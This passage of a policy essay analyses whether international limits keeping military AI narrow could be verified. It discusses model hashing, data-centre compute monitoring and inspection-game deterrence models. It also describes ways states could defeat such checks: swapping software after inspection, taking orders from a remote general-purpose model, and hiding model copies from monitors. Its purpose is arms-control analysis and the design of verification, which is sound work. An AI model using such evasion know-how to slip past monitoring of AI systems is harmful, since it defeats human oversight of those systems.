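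The standard can also change with the government. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* says the Reagan administration replaced the 1970s requirement of "adequate" verification with a stricter one, "effective" verification, which emphasised on-site inspection. Opponents of a limit can exploit such changes. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article on nuclear-testing talks, accuses opponents of a test ban of presenting ordinary uncertainty in American monitoring as a fatal flaw. Still, a sceptic with a political motive may also have a sound technical point, and McCone was describing a real way to cheat.

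### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this history to AI. Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, imagines a pact in which the United States and China declare and monitor every AI training run above a set amount of computation. Better analysis of the monitoring records would help each side catch undeclared runs, but it would also help each side deduce how often the other's laboratories run experiments, how reliable its chip supply is and how fast it could mobilise those chips in a crisis.

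Daley argues that this creates a feedback loop. Fear of such deductions leads the inspected state to release less data, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more intrusive monitoring and strengthens the original fear. Stored data add to the fear because the inspected state has to consider what its rival's future AI might extract from them. Better monitoring can therefore narrow the range of terms both states would accept.

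No AI agreement exists on which to test the loop, but the 1987 missile treaty shows that it is not inevitable, because a sensor built to reveal only one fact made that deal easier. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the outcome depends on whether an improvement raises τ faster than it raises W. Daley proposes monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state confirm what they collected, but concedes that it is still conjecture whether this could work for large AI computing sites against a hostile state.

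### Five questions for any limit

The history and the theory suggest five questions to ask of a proposed limit on military AI.

1. Can a rival see a violation? It might use its own satellites and spies, as with battleships, or need the other side's cooperation, as with enriched uranium.
2. How long is the breakout time, meaning the time a state needs to go from compliance to a militarily useful violation? A battleship took years. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model, as Daley points out, the warning has come too late.
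3. What else does checking disclose? The answer depends partly on what shares a site or a network with the thing under inspection, and negotiators can sometimes change that.
4. How ambiguous is the evidence? A half-built battleship was hard to explain away, whereas a tremor could be an earthquake. Ambiguity protects cheats, and it also exposes honest states to false accusations.
5. Does the proxy track the danger? A proxy is something observable that an agreement limits in place of the capability or conduct that causes concern. The SALT treaties counted missile launchers because satellites could not count warheads, and one launcher could carry several. A limit on computation has a similar weakness, since better algorithms may let a developer stay under the limit and still build the model that the limit was meant to prevent.

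## The argument that narrowness cannot be verified well enough

Suppose two rivals had agreed on one definition of narrowness and both meant to keep to it. Each would still want evidence that the other was complying. The argument against relying on a narrowness limit is that this evidence would never be good enough. It has six premises:

1. Nobody can see from outside a device how general its software is.
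2. Tests can show what a system does, but not what it is unable to do.
3. The owner can replace the software once the inspectors have left.
4. A narrow device can take its instructions from a general-purpose model somewhere else.
5. An inspection close enough to settle the matter would expose how the weapon works.
6. The anchor of an agreement needs better evidence than this.

If all six are true, a narrowness limit cannot be an anchor, but it could still be a supporting rule. Some of the six are much stronger than others.

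### Looking at the device

Lamberth and Scharre point out that a "smart" weapon may look just like a "dumb" one of the same type. An observer may be able to see the cameras on an autonomous vehicle but not the algorithm that uses them. A narrowness limit requires an even finer distinction, because the legal and the illegal weapon would both contain AI. Inspectors in a data centre would also find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted computations from prohibited ones, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025).

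In *AI Verification*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mittelsteadt (2021) proposes that inspectors start by opening a weapon's casing and looking at its chips. AI programs perform huge numbers of multiplications in parallel, and specialised chips do this much faster than ordinary processors. A large autonomous vehicle without such chips therefore probably isn't running demanding AI. Mittelsteadt concedes that the method is blunt and that a small drone might manage with an ordinary processor. The method is even less useful for checking narrowness, because a vehicle detector benefits from an AI chip just as a general-purpose model does. Unless the chip is plainly too weak for a general-purpose model, an inspector who finds it learns only that the weapon uses AI.

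Lamberth and Scharre suggest limiting what outsiders can see. For example, governments worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones could ban all small armed drones instead of only the smart ones. That would be easier to check, but it would replace the narrowness limit rather than make it verifiable. The premise that outsiders can't see how general an AI system is seems correct to me.

### Testing for an ability that is absent

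Inspectors with access to the software could give it tasks outside its permitted list and see whether it failed. But *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Oxford, makes the general point that a state can prove it has an ability by demonstrating it, while no single demonstration can prove it lacks one. Users often keep discovering new abilities in a model for months after its release, so test results give only a lower bound on what the model can do.

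Inspectors of other weapons have often faced an easier question. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), which draws on a database of the compliance arrangements in 33 treaties, contrasts asking whether a substance is present with asking whether a capability is dangerous. The second question calls for a judgement that some earlier inspections never required.

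A dishonest state could make this worse by submitting a weakened version of its model. Harack and colleagues think it is unclear whether even skilled examiners with full access to the model would catch every attempt.

A better approach is to look at how the developers made the model. A detector trained from scratch only on labelled pictures of vehicles will not write computer code. Inspectors with a trustworthy record of the training could therefore infer that the detector was narrow without testing for every ability it might have. Harack and colleagues suggest ways to check such a record, for example by training a well-understood algorithm on a random portion of the declared data to see whether the data are what the state says they are.

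This is a good answer for simple systems, but it works less well for distilled ones, whose training data can look ordinary. To trace such data, monitors would have to track everything that all large models produce, which Harack and colleagues call "gargantuan and probably infeasible". They see a similar gap in systems built from several models, since tests on one part may not show how it will work with the others. The premise about testing is therefore too sweeping, because it applies much more to general-purpose models and models derived from them than to an old-fashioned image detector.

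### Replacing the software after inspection

Even a perfect inspection shows only what is on a device that day. The owner can install different software the next morning. Lamberth and Scharre note that this is far quicker and easier than building another missile. A state that already had a suitable general-purpose model, and devices able to run it, could have a breakout time of minutes. It could also copy the same file to thousands of devices.

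One idea for making a swap detectable is to use a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a mathematical function computes from a file of any length. In Mittelsteadt's example, the 39,808 words of Genesis in the King James Version become a string of 64 characters. Changing one letter would produce a completely different string, and nobody can practically work backwards from the string to the text. Inspectors could therefore keep the hash of a weapon's approved software without keeping the software, then check it against a new hash on their next visit. Mittelsteadt also imagines a small unit on the weapon that computes the hash from time to time and broadcasts it, so that a rival would not have to wait for a visit.

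Continuous monitoring also carries risks. Harack and colleagues warn that a stream of compliance data could reveal how many devices a state is operating. Lamberth and Scharre describe an army that updates its software just before a conflict, only to improve its performance. The update would trigger an alert when both sides were most nervous, and the rival might conclude that the army was cheating.

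The alternative is to fix the approved code in hardware, using read-only memory or a purpose-built chip. A cheat would then have to replace parts in every weapon, which takes much longer than copying a file. But the owner could not correct faults or retrain a vehicle detector after the enemy had repainted its vehicles. Fixing the code in hardware solves the problem of updates for weapons whose software never needs to change, but few armed forces would want to depend on such weapons.

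### Orders from somewhere else

Even if inspectors know exactly which model a drone carries and nobody can change it, the drone can still receive messages. Harack and colleagues raise this as a way around limits on what a weapon may do automatically, since a remote system can send the command that the weapon's own software is not allowed to give. The same method would get around a narrowness limit, because the general-purpose model that plans the drone's mission could run elsewhere.

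Mittelsteadt proposes a checkpoint inside the weapon that accepts instructions only from approved sources, so that inspectors can trace each command back to a person. But the trace would end at that person's console. An officer who forwards a plan written by a general-purpose model sends the drone the same message as an officer who came up with the plan alone.

The need for a link makes this kind of cheating less valuable. Harack and colleagues expect a weapon that depends on a link to lose range and autonomy, because contact is hard to guarantee when the enemy is jamming radio signals, though they note that some drones avoid jamming by using a fibre-optic cable. A drone that needs only an occasional new task would lose less than one that needs constant guidance. But these losses do not help a rival detect the cheating, because the rival would still have to find the computer at the other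 end of the link.

### The price of a closer look

Deeper access would help with several of these problems, but it would also expose more secrets, and this trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets is unusually severe for weapons. Harack and colleagues observe that an adversary could use nearly any detail of a weapon's design to devise countermeasures. Even a test can leak information. A rival could include pictures of its own camouflage among the test images to find out whether the other side's model recognises it, and few facts about the loitering munition in Case A would be more useful to an enemy.

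Mittelsteadt's remedy is to let inspectors examine only part of the weapon. Engineers would divide a drone into subsystems and open the one that releases the weapon, while the operating system and anything else sensitive stayed closed. The inspectors would assume that the closed parts contained AI and check only that those parts could not give the order to fire. This design is sensible for a rule about who may fire, but it doesn't suit a narrowness limit, which a general-purpose model would violate wherever it was in the system. Inspectors checking a narrowness limit would most need to see the closed parts.

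A more promising idea is to have software do the inspecting. In *AI Verification*, an article for Lawfare, Harack (2026) describes how two parties can agree on a piece of test code and run it on one party's private data, so that the other party sees only the result. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated the approach. It relies on "confidential computing", a feature of some recent AI chips that keeps data secret while the chip processes them. Harack considers this feature good enough for commercial models but warns that it was not built to withstand a great power. Zero-knowledge proofs use mathematics to show that a computation was correct without revealing the data behind it, but the existing versions for AI do not conceal a model's architecture, which developers often treat as highly sensitive (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025).

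A right to inspect closely may also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows members to demand "challenge inspections" of each other, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, none has taken place. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say one reason is that states hesitate to accuse a violator that has a powerful patron. They suggest that anomalies in computing data should trigger inspections automatically. That could work for a data centre, but not for a drone in a crate, because it produces no such data.

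### Weapons compared with data centres

Harack and colleagues assess how far states could verify several kinds of AI agreement. They make four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers will be able to spread the training of a large model over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can achieve.
- Armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
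- Treaties may have to regulate that secret work in detail.

A scheme that works under these assumptions should also work in easier conditions. The study rates each kind of agreement twice, once as if states implemented it today and once as if they implemented it after five years of serious effort.

| What the agreement regulates | Verifiable today? | Verifiable after five years of serious effort? |
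|---|---|---|
| Computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Rules for weapons are slightly easier to verify today than rules for data centres, but in five years they will be much harder to verify by comparison. A data centre stays in one place, so both sides can inspect its equipment, install monitoring hardware and watch for tampering. That hardware would produce cryptographic commitments, which are short strings, much like hashes, that tie the owner to a particular set of data without revealing it. The owner could later bring the data to a neutral data centre under joint control, where agreed software would confirm that the data matched the commitments and check the data against the rules. Harack and colleagues think a crash programme could cover a few key sites in about a year, and that a more robust system covering more compute would take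 one to three years of intense effort. They see no comparable way to verify rules for weapons, which move around and operate in secret.

These ratings are expert judgements, and the authors acknowledge that important parts of the data-centre scheme still need research. The low rating for weapons may also be too pessimistic, since conditions could well turn out better than its two assumptions about training and algorithms. But the other two assumptions are not pessimistic for a limit on military AI, because such a limit has to regulate secret military uses.

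### Proving which model a device carries

For weapons, the least speculative way that Harack and colleagues find to show that an approved model is the one inside a device combines several of the techniques above. For the munition in Case A, it would work like this:

1. **Approval.** The state trains its vehicle detector in a monitored data centre. Agreed checks confirm that the model complies, and both sides record its fingerprint, which is a hash of the finished model.
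2. **Loading.** Technicians install the model on the munition in a facility that both sides have inspected. They compare fingerprints to make sure that it is the approved file.
3. **Encryption.** The munition encrypts the model with a secret key that only its own hardware holds. An enemy who captures the munition cannot read the model.
4. **A second fingerprint.** Encryption changes the file, so the hardware computes a new fingerprint from the encrypted version, and both sides record that as well.
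5. **The later check.** Inspectors take a munition from storage, or its wreckage from a battlefield, and compare the fingerprint of the model inside with the recorded one. A match shows that the owner has not replaced the model, and the inspectors never see the model itself.

If this worked, it would deal with both secret replacement and the exposure of the model to inspectors, but much of it does not exist. The paper reports no known device with the necessary hardware and no known facility for loading it, and describes the feasibility of both as very uncertain. Its optimistic estimate is several years of focused work. Even the approval step depends on data-centre monitoring that nobody has yet built.

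The key is particularly hard to protect. One suggestion is to derive it from the exact physical structure of an enclosure around the chip, so that tampering with the enclosure destroys the key. It is unknown whether such an enclosure could withstand ordinary use without deforming, which would destroy the key and disable the weapon. Checking wreckage also requires the stored model, or at least a log of it, to survive, and a loitering munition is designed to explode. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure processors that could enforce rules on AI chips, but it also treats their use in drones as more speculative than their use in data centres.

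Frequent updates would be difficult even if the scheme worked. In its strictest form, the hardware blows internal fuses after loading so that nobody can install another model. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out updates is a major problem, since software updates are common and often frequent. A looser form could allow updates, but every new model would need approval and every munition would have to go back to the loading facility. For a hypothetical fleet of 10,000 munitions that each need half an hour, one update would take 5,000 hours of work, so monthly updates would keep seven loading stations busy day and night.

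A rich state could pay for seven stations, but it would be much less willing to bring weapons back from the front in wartime and let its enemy learn each time it changed their software. An exemption for urgent updates would give a cheat the opportunity the scheme is meant to remove. The inspection rules would also go out of date. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that the chemical weapons protocols of 1997 still largely hold, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

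The fingerprint shows only that the model in the munition is the approved one. The approval step still has to establish that the model is narrow, and the fingerprint cannot show who is sending the munition its orders.

### How good the evidence has to be

Wan, Miars and colleagues write in *Trust but Quantify* (2026) that an arms control agreement "is only as strong as its ability to verify compliance". The Biological Weapons Convention is a counterexample, since states accepted it without a verification system. Harack and colleagues attribute this partly to the great powers' belief that secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security. Chemical weapons seemed more useful in war, and states agreed to ban them completely only after spending decades working out how to verify a ban.

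States therefore demand more evidence when they could lose more from being deceived. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which studies arms control at Uppsala University, similarly finds that the most durable verification systems arose where rivals had everything to lose if cheating went undetected and had no other way to discover it.

The Pentagon is putting frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks, which suggests it thinks general-purpose models add significantly to military power. Rivals that value the technology this highly would probably reject weak evidence and insist on catching any militarily significant violation in time to respond, the standard that Mittelsteadt quotes from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense. A software swap takes minutes, and a rival would discover it only in the wreckage after an attack, so checks on narrowness clearly fail this standard.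 Mittelsteadt adds that weaker checks may still discourage a state that is unsure whether it would be caught, but Nitze's standard is the right one for an anchor.

Cold War negotiators faced a similar problem, because neither side would readily let the other count the warheads on a missile or the bombs on an aircraft. The Arms Control Association's *Deter and Downsize* describes how the negotiators assigned each type of missile or bomber a default number of weapons, based on the most it could carry. The equivalent for AI would be to treat every machine able to run a general-purpose model as if it were running one. Inspectors could then ignore the software, but the limit would be on hardware.

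### The argument applied to the three cases

The argument is strongest for Case C, the drone that receives its tasks by radio. This drone could pass an inspection of its chips and carry the model that both sides had approved. Its training record could show no violation even though a general-purpose model had supplied the labels. These checks would not reveal that another general-purpose model was choosing its tasks. The evidence of a violation would be in a computer that might be hundreds of miles away, and the drone would not necessarily contain any record of where that computer was.

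The argument is right about the munition in Case A, but it matters less there. A rival would struggle to confirm that the munition was narrow, because the design is secret and the owner can change the software. But to cheat, the owner would have to fit a general-purpose model onto hardware chosen for a vehicle detector, and the model could be useful only during one short flight. That may not amount to a militarily significant violation, even across a large stockpile.

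The argument is weakest in the long run for Case B, the agent that drafts target lists and plans in a headquarters. There is no weapon to take apart, and the agent runs in a data centre, where monitors could watch continuously for a change of model. Today the argument still holds, because states cannot yet verify rules about computation in data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes it a condition of this kind of oversight that monitors know of every running copy of a model. The argument would therefore also hold for any copy of the agent hidden from monitors, which a headquarters could keep on a few undeclared servers.

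Still, people who worry about losing control of AI have in mind something much closer to a capable agent at headquarters than to a munition. If monitoring of data centres develops as Harack and colleagues expect, rivals could check for such agents without opening any weapons. They would then rely on a rule about what data centres may run, and the narrowness of each drone and munition would matter much less to the agreement.

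## The argument that imperfect verification still deters

A tram passenger who knows that inspectors check only one tram in ten may still buy a ticket if the fine is high enough. A government thinking of breaking an arms agreement can likewise weigh what it would gain against the chance of being caught and the penalty. If it decides that cheating isn't worth the risk, weak checks on whether military AI stays narrow might be good enough, even though they would miss most violations.

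### The basic condition

Suppose that complying with an agreement is worth 0 to a state. Cheating gains it G if its rival misses the violation and costs it L if its rival catches it. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth on average

(1 − p)G − pL

The state complies when this is zero or less, which means when

p ≥ G/(G + L)

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for arms control treaties in general. Detection can be unlikely and still deter if getting caught is costly enough:

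| Gain if missed (G) | Loss if caught (L) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 30 | 40 | 43% |
| 30 | 5 | 86% |

A narrowness limit tends to fall towards the bottom of the table. Fast breakout raises G, because a state that can swap its software in minutes may gain the full military benefit before anyone reacts. A weak response lowers L.

L also depends on whether a violator keeps its gain after being caught. Inspectors can watch a state cut up a missile, but they can't confirm that it has deleted every copy of a file. If the violator keeps its gain, G, and loses F to the rival's punishment, L is only F − G. When F is less than G, cheating leaves the violator better off even if detection is certain.

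One reply is that the injured state can change its software quickly too. If both sides still have general-purpose models in civilian use, the cheat's advantage lasts only until the other side installs its own. G would then be small in a long war, though perhaps not in a surprise attack.

### Detection in time

The probability of detection, p, should count only detection that leaves time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this in a model of two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development. In its main example, a pause that holds is worth 2.5 to each country. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if its rival fails to respond, but 1.0 if the rival finds out in time and an open race follows. The gain from successful cheating, G, is therefore 0.7 and the loss from being caught, L, is 1.5, so a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating. Gan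 acknowledges that no evidence guides some of the values behind these payoffs.

At the start of the pause, the weaker country would need 12 months to catch up in secret, so its rival has 12 months to notice and respond. If discoveries come at random but at a steady rate, a 32% chance of discovery within 12 months corresponds to an average wait of 31 months, or about 2.6 times the response window. If a software change pays off within a day, monitors would have to discover such changes within 2.6 days on average to have the same chance of catching one in time. Monitoring equipment in a data centre might manage that, but inspectors who visit an ammunition depot a few times a year could not.

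Deterring a rival also takes much less monitoring than being sure that it is deterred. At Gan's threshold, a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time, and cutting that figure to 10% would take six times as much monitoring. This matters for the choice of an anchor, because the parties never know each other's true G and L. A government may have deterred its rival without being able to tell, and it would then have little reason to comply itself.

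Monitoring can reduce the gain from cheating (G) as well as raise the chance of detection (p). *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification makes an AI agreement more stable by making it harder for a defector to build a large lead. This applies to violations that take time, such as training a new model. Monitoring does little about a model that the defector finished before the agreement began.

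### Many hidden items or one

The more violations a state has to hide, the more likely it is to be caught, even if each one is hard to find. Suppose a state secretly puts general-purpose models into 50 munitions and inspectors have an independent 5% chance of finding each one. The chance of missing all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the inspectors have about a 92% chance of finding at least one.

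It is generous to assume that the inspections are independent. If there is a 50% chance that the state has found a trick that defeats every inspection, the overall chance of detection falls to 46%.

Repeated checks on one item add up in a similar way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example from data protection in which an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and finds 80% of the faults in those inspected. The chance of catching a particular fault is 32% in the first year and 69% over three years. The chance rises this way only if the fault stays where it is. A state that needs only one concealed copy of a general-purpose model can move it between visits, and may have finished using it before the second visit. A 5% chance of finding that copy on one visit would then remain roughly 5% over several.

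Sampling therefore works best against the cheating that matters least, such as hiding general-purpose models across a stockpile of the munitions in Case A. It is much less effective against a concealed copy of the headquarters agent in Case B. However, the agent's users would be harder to hide than its weights, because officers would have to read the plans it drafts for an army.

### Alarms that may be false

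An imperfect check also raises false alarms about honest states. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a state is cheating, and inspectors have a test that catches 60% of cheats but also raises an alarm for 20% of honest states. Out of 1,000 such states, the 100 cheats would set off 60 alarms and the 900 honest states would set off 180, so only 60 of the 240 alarms, or 25%, would be true. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, which combines the evidence from the test with how likely cheating was beforehand. If the test caught 90% of cheats and raised an alarm for 2% of honest states, 90 out of 108 alarms, or 83%, would be true.

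A government that knows three out of four alarms are false will hesitate to punish anyone, which lowers L. If it punishes every alarm anyway, honest states suffer as well and have less to gain from staying honest. With f as the false-alarm rate, and the same loss L whether the accusation is true or false, the chance of catching a cheat has to satisfy

p ≥ (G + fL)/(G + L)

For G = 10 and L = 40, a 20% false-alarm rate raises the required detection rate from 20% to 36%, which the weaker test still meets. If L is only 5, the required rate is 73%, and the weaker test fails. Checks on military software could easily have a high false-alarm rate, since legitimate updates can trigger them.

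The 10% in this example would not stay fixed, however, because states respond to how good the test is. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, uses this to criticise officials in the Reagan administration who wanted verification to leave as little ambiguity as possible. In one of his examples, an observer replaces a poor test with a much better one:

| | Poor test | Better test |
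|---|---|---|
| Cheats it catches | 30% | 76% |
| Honest states it wrongly flags | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that the other side cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Chance that a flag is correct | 63% | 50% |

When the better test flags a violation, the observer is less certain that one occurred, because the other side now rarely dares to cheat. The observer is still much better off, so an ambiguous alarm does not prove that a verification system is bad. O'Neill's result comes from a model with invented payoffs, but the reasoning does not depend on the exact numbers.

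### Inspection games

The calculations so far mostly treat the inspectors' behaviour as given. An inspection game is a mathematical model of verification in which an inspecting state and an inspected state each choose what to do while anticipating the other's choice. According to *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996), researchers first applied these models to arms control in about 1961, for a nuclear test ban. After 1968 they turned to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and added the statistics of measurement error, because inspectors had to account for quantities of nuclear material. From 1985 they worked on more demanding agreements, including the Chemical Weapons Convention.

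*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher 1962) studied an inspector who has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer series of events, such as tremors that might be nuclear tests. The inspected state can count the visits, so it can cheat safely once the inspections run out. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2014) gives a general solution that can be used to work out small cases. Suppose there are three periods and one inspection, and a state loses as much by being caught as it gains from a successful violation. As long as the inspection is unused, the inspector should use it with probability 1/4 in the first period, 1/3 in the second and 1 in the third. The inspected state can still expect to gain half the value of a successful violation. With two inspections, it can expect only a seventh. Small differences in a quota can therefore matter a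 great deal, which was important when Dresher wrote because the test-ban talks were stuck on the number of inspections.

A state has no reason to pay for inspections if its rival is certain to comply, but the rival would cheat if it were never inspected. Suppose G = 10 and L = 40, an inspection always finds a violation if there is one, each inspection costs the inspecting state 1, and catching a violation saves it 20. When the two sides choose simultaneously, the only stable outcome is that the inspector inspects 20% of the time and the rival cheats 5% of the time. At that rate of cheating, an inspection saves on average exactly what it costs, because 5% of 20 is 1. Some cheating always remains, because without it the inspector would stop inspecting.

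Now suppose the inspecting state announces a binding commitment to inspect 21% of the time. Cheating would lose the rival 0.5 on average, so it complies every time. The inspector inspects only slightly more often than before, but cheating falls from 5% to nothing. The announcement works because the inspector can no longer cut inspections to save money when the rival complies. Michael Maschler described this "inspector leadership" in the 1960s, and von Stengel shows that it also holds over many periods and several intended violations, as long as the inspector has inspections left. Avenhaus finds the same pattern where the downside of inspecting is false alarms. Guaranteed compliance is then impossible if both sides choose simultaneously, but a credible announcement restores it.

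The inspector does have to keep its promise to inspect. Avenhaus mentions that Munich's city treasurer complained that fines from ticket inspectors covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. A finance ministry could make the same complaint about treaty inspectors who never find anything, although they may find nothing because they are deterring violations. Von Stengel imagines deciding when to inspect with a "roulette wheel", a random device whose odds both sides can verify. A treaty could have a neutral body run one, which would make a promise to inspect fairly believable.

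A promise to accuse a rival of cheating is harder to believe. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, describes a strategy from Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour's *Game Theory and National Security* for an inspecting state with a fixed, imperfect detector. The state commits to probabilities of accusing its rival or accepting that it complied, and sometimes does one or the other without consulting the detector. The right probabilities make compliance the rival's best choice. O'Neill objects to models of this general kind because they require a government to accuse its rival even when it would rather preserve the treaty and thinks the rival is innocent. The rival has good reason to doubt such a commitment unless something forces the government to keep it.

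*Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman, 1989) finds, among other paradoxes, that better verification technology gets less use. The numbers above give one example. The inspector needs to inspect 20% of the time if an inspection always finds a violation, and 40% of the time if it finds only half of violations. If it finds fewer than 20%, even constant inspection does not deter. A test for narrowness that a state could fool nine times out of ten would therefore not deter violations in this example, however credibly the inspector announced it.

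### Violators, compliers and deterrables

All this assumes that the inspecting state knows what its rival wants. In a paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Weissenberger drops that assumption and has the inspecting state assign a probability to each of three kinds of rival. Violators cheat regardless of the checks. Compliers keep the agreement even if nobody checks. Deterrables would like to cheat, but a good enough verification system stops them.

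This division gives a rule for when verification is worth having at all. Say that correctly accepting a rival's compliance is worth 1 to the inspecting state, missing a violation is worth 0 and wrongly accusing a complier is worth u. If the rival is certainly not a violator, a system designed to deter is better than accepting every claim of compliance when

probability of a deterrable > (1 − u) × false-alarm rate

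If u is 0.5, a system with a 20% false-alarm rate is worth using when the chance that the rival is deterrable exceeds 10%. With a 2% false-alarm rate, the chance only has to exceed 1%. When the rival is unlikely to be deterrable, Weissenberger's inspecting state stops trying to deter and bases its threshold for an accusation on how likely it thinks a violation is. Checks can still limit the damage a violator does, but they won't prevent the violation.

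The same government could belong to different groups for different parts of a narrowness limit. It might be a complier for Case A, because its engineers see no use for a general-purpose model in a loitering munition. It might be deterrable for the linked drone in Case C but a violator for the headquarters agent, if it believes the side with the better agent will win. It could also change groups, since a government that fears it is about to lose a war has little reason to worry about sanctions. The deterrence argument is strongest for moderately useful violations in peacetime, so it doesn't address much of what rivals fear.

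### After detection

L is a prediction about how other governments will behave. Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, written for the RAND Corporation, that the risk of detection may not deter a state unless the state also fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He considered world opinion, the injured country's political reaction and two kinds of military response, one that restores the situation that would have existed without an agreement and one that goes further.

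In 1961 Fred Iklé asked, "After Detection—What?" *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) recounts his answers. Iklé expected little from world opinion because "memory is so short". He thought an injured government might overlook a violation to protect other policies that seemed more promising. Restorative measures might also fail to deter, since a cheat could reason that it would end up no worse off than without the treaty, a view Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He argued that to deter cheating, a government had to be ready to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

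The basic condition shows when Iklé's worry is justified. If the response is restorative, meaning it only puts the parties where they would be without a treaty, L is whatever the treaty was worth to the cheat. In Gan's example that is 1.5, more than twice the gain from cheating, so a restorative response is enough. But for a state that expected to do just as well without the treaty, L is zero and the required chance of detection is 100%. The obvious response to a breach of a narrowness limit is to field one's own general-purpose models. That is restorative, so it would deter only states that wanted military AI to stay narrow.

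Near-certain detection did not deter the Soviet Union from building a huge early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, in a location that violated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) concludes that Soviet leaders built it because they expected a response they could accept. The United States demanded for more than six years that they dismantle it, and eventually succeeded, helped by the change to Gorbachev's government. The study's other cases are German rearmament after the Treaty of Versailles, Iraq and North Korea. In three of the four cases, the violator generally cared more about cheating than the enforcers cared about stopping it. The study acknowledges that it selected only cases of violation, so it cannot show how often the fear of a response has deterred cheating.

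Another problem is that most members of a large agreement may not feel threatened by a particular violation. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's breach, and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq's. If one army secretly used a general-purpose agent for planning, its main rival would care a great deal, but distant states would hardly care at all. The rival would also have to persuade them with technical evidence, some of which it might want to keep secret.

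### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a case where p is close to zero. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but Prior (2026) notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that it has no independent inspection body. Wan, Tefera and colleagues find in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that nearly 40% of 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 have no oversight. So states are willing to sign bans they cannot check, though the count does not measure how many of them complied.

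The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Reagan administration correctly cited the outbreak as evidence of a violation, but it also made a doubtful accusation that the Soviet Union and its allies had used toxins known as "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Roberts writes that the administration's failure to win support for the yellow-rain charges led many allies to conclude that America could not be trusted to handle the evidence accurately. No inspection body existed that could have determined which accusation was sound.

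Outsiders learned the scale of the programme largely from people who had worked in it, beginning with the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Russia, Britain and the United States then set up a joint process to bring Russia back into compliance, but Roberts describes lingering concerns almost a decade later.

This counts against the claim that an unverified ban deters. The Soviet government wanted the weapons, had little fear of formal detection and faced no serious penalty, so the basic condition implies that it would cheat. Most other members seem to have complied, but that is weak evidence of deterrence because many had no use for the weapons. The United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969, before the convention existed. In Weissenberger's terms, the convention has relied mainly on compliers.

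A limit that keeps military AI narrow would need stronger checks than the Biological Weapons Convention has, because more people would be tempted to break it. By 1972 many officers doubted that biological weapons were useful in battle. In contrast, most of the Pentagon's staff have already used a general-purpose AI model, and the limit would require each of them to give up a tool that makes their work easier.

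### What an unverified rule could still do

Koch and her co-authors nevertheless consider the Biological Weapons Convention worthwhile. They expect states to violate some unverifiable agreements, but think such agreements can still be valuable for setting international norms, which are shared expectations that make some conduct damaging to admit. The Soviet Union had to hide its programme and lie about Sverdlovsk, which would have been unnecessary if the weapons had been legal.

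Wan, Tefera and colleagues make a similar argument about the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, which 111 states signed, though the United States, Russia and China did not. They say the norm has done real damage to the reputations of countries that use the weapons. But Russia and Ukraine have both used them openly, so that damage was evidently not enough to deter them in a major war. Cluster bombs leave unexploded bomblets that journalists can photograph. A norm against using general-purpose models to plan attacks would be much weaker, because that use leaves no comparable evidence and nobody could tell who had broken the norm.

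Insiders could provide some of the missing evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that world leaders publicly declare covert frontier AI development a serious offence, even for people acting on a superior's orders. It also suggests interviews with officials likely to know about secret projects, and search warrants that an international judge could approve. A narrowness rule could support similar measures for military AI. An engineer who saw a forbidden AI agent in a headquarters could then report a breach of the law instead of a policy they disliked.

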